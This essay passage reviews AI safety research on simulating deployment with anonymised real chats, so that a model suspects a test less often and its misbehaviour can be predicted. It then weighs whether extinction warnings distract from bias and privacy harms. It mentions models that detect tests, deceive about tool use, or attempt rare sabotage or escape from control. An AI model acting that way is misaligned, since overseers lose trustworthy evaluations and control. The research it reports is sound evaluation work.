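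Developers can also make a model less likely to suspect a test by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The model suspected a test about as rarely as models do in ordinary use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the method correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 84% of the time. It covered both forbidden content and deception about tool use, so one method could help developers predict present harms and some warning signs of a loss of control.

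It is better suited to common faults than to rare, disastrous ones. The researchers set out to detect new kinds of misconduct that occurred in at least about three in 100,000 conversations. A model that attempted serious sabotage once in ten million conversations would probably pass. Rare opportunities are also hard to simulate. The AI Security Institute notes that a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever it gets a high-stakes task that nobody would yet give to an AI. It has much less reason to suspect a résumé or an email, so researchers may be able to build convincing tests for bias and privacy long before they can build them for attempts to escape control.

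### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Even if the two kinds of work share tools, they could compete for attention. A writer in The Wire Science asked why people who profit from AI lead the calls to focus on existential risk, and suggested that addressing a hypothetical threat would require "far less sacrifice" from them than addressing the harms their products already cause. On this argument, talk of extinction helps companies avoid rules on bias and privacy.

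*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

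*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a refutation of the charge, which goes too far. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a legislature has limited time and a company has a limited budget. Lazar and Nelson's complaint was about which teams companies fund, which a survey of the public can't measure. Reading a few headlines is also different from seeing years of news coverage.

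Tracking budgets, staff and legislation would give better evidence. Suppose a funder suddenly gave much more to research on loss of control. If spending on fairness and privacy then fell at the organisations that received the money, but not at similar ones that didn't, that would support the charge that loss of control distracts from these other harms. If spending on both rose, that would suggest the two kinds of work help each other. The same comparison could test the opposite worry, that work on chatbots' manners and politics takes researchers away from preventing a catastrophe.

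People who fear extinction may also have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public action, while concern rises when messages deal with closer threats, such as losing a job or damage to mental health. But concern about jobs won't necessarily become support for controls on advanced AI. Researchers could test this by showing people one kind of message or the other, then checking weeks later whether they had contacted a representative or backed a specific law on each kind of risk.
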